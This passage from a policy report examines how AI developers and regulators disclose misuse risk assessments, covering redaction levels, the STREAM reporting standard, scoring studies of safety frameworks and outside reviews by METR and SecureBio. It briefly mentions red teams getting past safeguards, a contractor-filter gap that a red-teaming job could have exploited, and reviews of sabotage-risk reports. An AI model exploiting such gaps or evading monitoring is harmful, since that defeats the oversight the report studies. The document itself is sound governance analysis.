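In the table, "required" means that developers covered by the law, or those that have signed or adopted the document, must produce the record. "Absent" includes cases where a developer has to give only an overall risk level, without separate estimates of severity and likelihood. The company columns cover only the policies named, not any separate documents that the companies keep for legal compliance.

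| Record | NIST, second draft | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat profile or scenario | Recommended | Required | Absent | Absent | Required | Required from High upwards | Required at critical levels |
| Severity | Recommended | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required at critical levels |
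| Likelihood | Recommended | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required at critical levels |
| Test evidence | Recommended | Required | Required in summary | Required in summary | Required | Required | Required |
| Residual risk | Recommended | Required | Absent | Absent | Required | Required from High upwards | Required at critical levels |
| Incidents | Recommended | Required within 2 to 15 days | Required within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Required within 72 hours | Required for lapses in safeguards | Absent | Absent |

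## Deciding what to publish and having it reviewed

Outsiders can't check the estimate of $26 million in residual risk from the developer in the extortion example without records of how the red team attacked the safeguards and which attempts succeeded. Publishing those records could help extortion groups, but keeping them secret also protects poor work, because readers can't tell an estimate supported by confidential evidence from one supported by nothing.

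An information hazard is information that is dangerous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as detailed instructions for acquiring chemical or biological weapons and little-known facts about particular pathogens. It also mentions attention hazards, such as a statement that a model greatly helps with one step of a process. The statement contains no science, but someone may learn from it where to start.

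For chemical and biological misuse, NIST says a developer can usually publish its assessment methods, the categories of actor it considered and the factors it used to set priorities. It may give only a limited group access to detailed threat profiles, estimates for particular scenarios and routes to harm. The public can then judge the assessment's scope but not check its conclusions.

NIST's advice on cyber misuse is more open, for good reasons. Defenders already publish catalogues of attack techniques, and companies can protect themselves only against techniques they know about. They can also fix many software flaws within days, while a new vaccine takes much longer. The main exception is information about flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

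Whether a disclosure helps attackers can depend on when it is published. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its contractors' biological filters in August 2026, four months after it had closed. The Next Web noted a footnote in which the company said that a red-teaming job at one of its vendors would have given an attacker access. If the company had published that footnote while the gap was open, attackers could have learned from it that they could get access by applying for such a job.

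### Levels of disclosure

| Level | Who reads it | What it can contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Anyone | Methods, types of actor, overall results | Readers can't check a result that depends on withheld evidence |
| Marked redaction | Anyone | The same, with visible gaps and a reason for each | "Public safety" could describe a dangerous protocol or an embarrassing result |
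| Version for outside reviewers | A few specialists with a duty of confidentiality | Nearly everything | The public has to trust the reviewers |
| Version for government | Officials, some with security clearance | Everything, including evidence that touches on state secrets | Officials may be unable to publish their opinion |

The European Code already requires a version for government, and NIST suggests that government agencies study sensitive misuse risks in classified settings. Anthropic also promises to share its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 staff, who can object if the public version leaves out too much.

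Anthropic's scaling policy allows it to redact a report to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or people's privacy, among other reasons. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and should try to give a brief reason, although it warns that many of these reasons will be very general. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which is labelled as a redacted version, also left out "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". A reader could reasonably object to this omission, because if a company changed its analysis several times before publication, the earlier versions would help show how firmly the evidence supports the final one.

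Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a risk report is "significantly redacted" and also covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if people with only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated research, regardless of its ability to help with weapons. Anthropic could therefore redact most of a chapter on biological weapons without having to obtain a review, as long as no model in the report had crossed the research threshold. The company's oversight trust can request a review at any time, but according to thezvi it had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

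### A public summary of the extortion assessment

The extortion developer could publish most of its conclusions in one paragraph:

> Small criminal groups that extort companies with 200 to 2,000 employees could use this model to search their victims' networks. With their present tools, they cause losses of about $200 million a year. Unrestricted access to the model would add about $130 million (90% interval: $65 million to $254 million). Safeguards remove an estimated 80% of the increase, which leaves $26 million, below the $50 million limit the board set before testing began. The company expects 113 successful attacks in the first year, and will reconsider the release if the safeguards remove less than 73% of the increase. This version omits two passages, one on the methods that got past the safeguards and one on the results for each product. An outside reviewer has read both.

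The summary names an actor, a baseline, a limit and a prediction without giving the groups anything they could use. It leaves out how often the company's monitoring detects an attack, because a group that learned the rate was 40% would know that its attack would probably go undetected.

The results for each product are also sensitive. Safeguards remove only 30% of the potential harm from vetted security firms, and the groups could use that figure to work out whose accounts to steal. Deleting that row from the table wouldn't hide the figure, because anyone could subtract the chat app's $5 million and the programming interface's $14 million from the $26 million total to get $7 million. The same subtraction for harm without safeguards gives $10 million, and the drop from $10 million to $7 million is 30%.

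The developer could instead combine the programming interface and the vetted firms into one row, with $80 million of potential harm, of which safeguards remove 74%. Readers would then not see that the vetted firms account for 27% of the residual risk. An outside reviewer who has seen the full table should therefore state publicly whether the missing figures would change a reader's opinion of the release.

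For a biological threat, the summary would be much less detailed. Under NIST's division, the developer could keep the type of actor and a description of its methods, but might have to drop the estimates for each scenario and the table of tasks.

### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM stands for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories, and each criterion has a minimum requirement and a stricter one. An entry scores one point for meeting the stricter requirement, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and zero otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so a single entry seldom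 has to meet all 28.

McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly simple to extend to cyber tests. The last column of this table applies it to an invented test of the extortion profile's main bottleneck.

| Category and number of criteria | What an entry should contain | Entry for the extortion example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The threat and ability concerned, the scores that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer | Tests whether the model can find valuable data in an unfamiliar network. A score below 10%, fixed in advance, would rule out useful help. One sample search follows. |
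| Construction and marking (9) | The number and format of the tasks, who wrote the marking rules, and how anyone checked them | 200 searches in simulated networks. Two security testers wrote the rules for success, and a third checked them. |
| Elicitation (3) | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and limits | The release version without refusals, with command-line tools and up to six hours per search. |
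| Performance (3) | Scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | 46% (95% interval 39% to 53%) from one run per search, and 52% with twice the time. |
| Baseline (5) | Who the human participants were and how they did, or a reason for having none | Twelve network administrators from two firms scored 61%. |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion, what would refute it, a forecast, the time allowed for interpretation, and any disagreements | The model can help with the bottleneck. A trial showing no benefit to human users would refute this. The next model will probably match the administrators. The assessors had nine days, and one of four disagreed. |

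For the first category, McCaslin and colleagues give a sample entry on laboratory troubleshooting. The imagined actors are a small group of novices with about $15,000. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it does have that ability, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than working in a laboratory.

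They also show how to publish a sample question on a dangerous subject. The developer blacks out the pathogen and the procedure but reports how many steps and words it removed, and that the question was of about average difficulty. Readers learn how demanding the test is without learning how to carry out the procedure. If even that would reveal too much, the developer can give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. STREAM doesn't deduct points for details withheld in this way.

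McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to judge only the reporting. A developer could describe a badly designed test completely and get full marks, so a high score doesn't mean the model is safe, or even that the test was good. STREAM also requires the information to appear in the model report itself. This creates some repetition but saves readers from searching several papers for the human baseline.

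STREAM's restriction to benchmarks is more serious. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that benchmarks were the only biological tests in use whose published results outsiders could clearly interpret, because developers disclosed too little about the others. STREAM therefore improves reporting on the tests that were already reported most clearly. Anthropic now relies mainly on expert red-teaming and human trials to make its judgement on novel weapons, and McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance for uplift studies.

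### Studies that score published documents

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three system cards from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the entry independently, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

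| Developer and model | Criteria at least partly met | A missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | The effect of using an easier answer format |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test | A sample question from a private set of 33 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Human scores for comparison |

The missing details could change a reader's conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test when asked to choose one correct answer per question, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that created the test, asked the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other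 publications and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three.

The study checked three documents against 23 criteria. At least one document fully or partly met each of 16 criteria, so most developers could improve by copying one another. None of the documents met the other seven, which included giving sample questions, describing elicitation in full and stating what result would refute the conclusion.

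The three companies published these documents before STREAM existed, so the low scores don't show that they ignored it. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that disclosed more than most, so a typical developer would probably have scored lower. All three scorers had helped write STREAM, and another group might have valued different details.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that examined safety frameworks rather than system cards. It scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 25% means the company addresses the criterion partially with limited information, and 50% means moderate coverage with important gaps. The risk identification and risk analysis columns are the most relevant to threat profiles, severity and likelihood.

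| Developer | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% |
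| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% |

A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. No framework gave probability or severity scores for its risk models. None expressed the tolerated risk as a combination of probability and severity, or set a measurable requirement for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The extortion developer's $50 million limit and 73% condition would fill these last two gaps.

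The overall scores are a poor guide to individual practices. Cohere came last but had the clearest process for ranking risks by likelihood and severity, and published ratings from low to very high for different harms. Rankings also depend on what a study counts. AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues gave them almost equal scores because Meta made firmer written commitments on risk modelling and monitoring.

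The scores measure what companies promise, and a company might do more or less than it promises. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues work, also helped write the framework of G42, which placed third. Anthropic, Google and Meta have revised their frameworks since the study, so its scores shouldn't be quoted as current, but they are still useful for identifying what to look for in the new versions.

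### How five developers present a threat

To find the parts of a misuse risk assessment, a reader has to combine a company's system cards with its framework.

| Developer | Threat profile | Likelihood | Severity | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Short profiles in its thresholds, longer ones in risk reports | Ratings such as "low", with some numerical ranges for novel weapons | COVID-19 as a yardstick for novel weapons | Numerical meanings for its ratings |
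| OpenAI | Capability levels, High and Critical, for each tracked category | None in its framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | The chance that the harm will occur |
| Google DeepMind | Alert thresholds and critical capability levels for each domain | Part of a safety case once a model reaches a critical level | The same | A clear statement of how much risk it tolerates |
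| Meta | Named outcomes, each with a scenario and the abilities it would require | None in its 2025 framework | Outcomes in words, such as "widespread economic damage" | The individual steps of each scenario, which it withholds |
| xAI | Five steps in the design of a biological or chemical weapon | None in its 2025 framework | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | A tolerance for loss of control |

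Meta and xAI gave more concrete descriptions of how harm might happen than the other ten companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues. But a good framework is of limited use if the company doesn't report results against it. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had promised to share test results. Its draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests, but the final version of August 2025 left them out.

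Anthropic publishes by far the longest argument. Its August 2026 risk report has 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). However, the commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the report's treatment of chemical and biological weapons as less formalised than its treatment of misalignment.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind make it easier to see whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. When OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, readers can look up what the rating means, but not how many attacks OpenAI expects or how much damage the remaining ones would do. An insurer setting premiums for mid-sized companies would learn little from the rating alone.

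### Outside review

A reviewer with access to confidential evidence can tell the public whether that evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. They should also not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. Reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

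These reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, and they say where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk further. They also assess the redactions, including whether the missing material matters to any disagreement. They can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. Anthropic may send them the report up to a week after its board receives it, and the chief executive has already approved it by then. A review could appear five weeks after the decision it examines. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board considers the report.

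For chemical and biological risks, SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report describes how such a review can work. The assessor sees all the non-public data behind the company's judgement, asks follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusion about the risk. This suits biological threats because the public version has to leave out so much.

SecureBio is well qualified, but its other roles show how small the field is. It created several of the biological tests that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4, and two of its staff helped write STREAM. An organisation that designed a test knows its weaknesses best but may be slow to conclude that the test no longer works, so a second reviewer who had no part in designing it would help.

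The outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 asked for a review like SecureBio's at every major release. Anthropic had given third parties a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as its ability to act autonomously, but had disclosed no independent assessment of the non-public evidence on chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers found this highly concerning, given how few experts the company's conclusion depended on.

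Their request is reasonable for a model close to a threshold. For a minor update, meeting it could take weeks of scarce specialists' time, and a comparison with an already reviewed model would usually be enough. If a company has only days between finishing a model and releasing it, a reviewer could examine the evidence from earlier versions first and then check what has changed.

METR's reviews show what access to confidential material can add, although they cover misalignment and automated research rather than misuse. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating of the risk from automated research as "very low". In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report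 broadly as the update anticipated.

Other reviews were more favourable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, found that the unredacted report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

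A reviewer can give readers much of this benefit in one sentence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, no company had withheld information from the public version that was important to METR's conclusions. A misuse assessment could include the same kind of statement without revealing anything about a weapon.

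### Ten questions for judging a published assessment

1. **Who would cause the harm, and how?** Look for a specific type of actor and a chain of tasks. "Malicious users" could mean a bored teenager or a government.
2. **What would the model change?** The assessment should identify the tasks where the model helps and explain whether any of them is the bottleneck.
3. **How large is the harm, and in what unit?** A typical loss without an average or a severe case may hide most of the damage.
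4. **How likely is it, with and without the model?** Words such as "low" need a numerical range, and any claim about marginal risk needs a named baseline.
5. **How closely do the tests resemble the misuse?** If the model passed an easy test, the result says little. If it failed a realistic one, check how many attempts it had.
6. **How hard did the testers try?** The document should give the model version, the active safeguards, the time and computing budget, and the number of experts on any panel.
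7. **Do the safeguards cover every way of reaching the model?** Check for contractors, trusted customers and cloud platforms as well as the public app, and for evidence from people who tried to get past the safeguards.
8. **What level of risk would have stopped the release?** A limit is much more convincing if the developer set it before seeing the results and left a margin for error.
9. **What is missing, and who outside the company has seen it?** Look for marked redactions, a reason for each, and a reviewer who says whether the missing material matters.
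10. **What would show that the assessment is wrong?** The best answer is a dated prediction, together with a comparison between the developer's last prediction and what happened.
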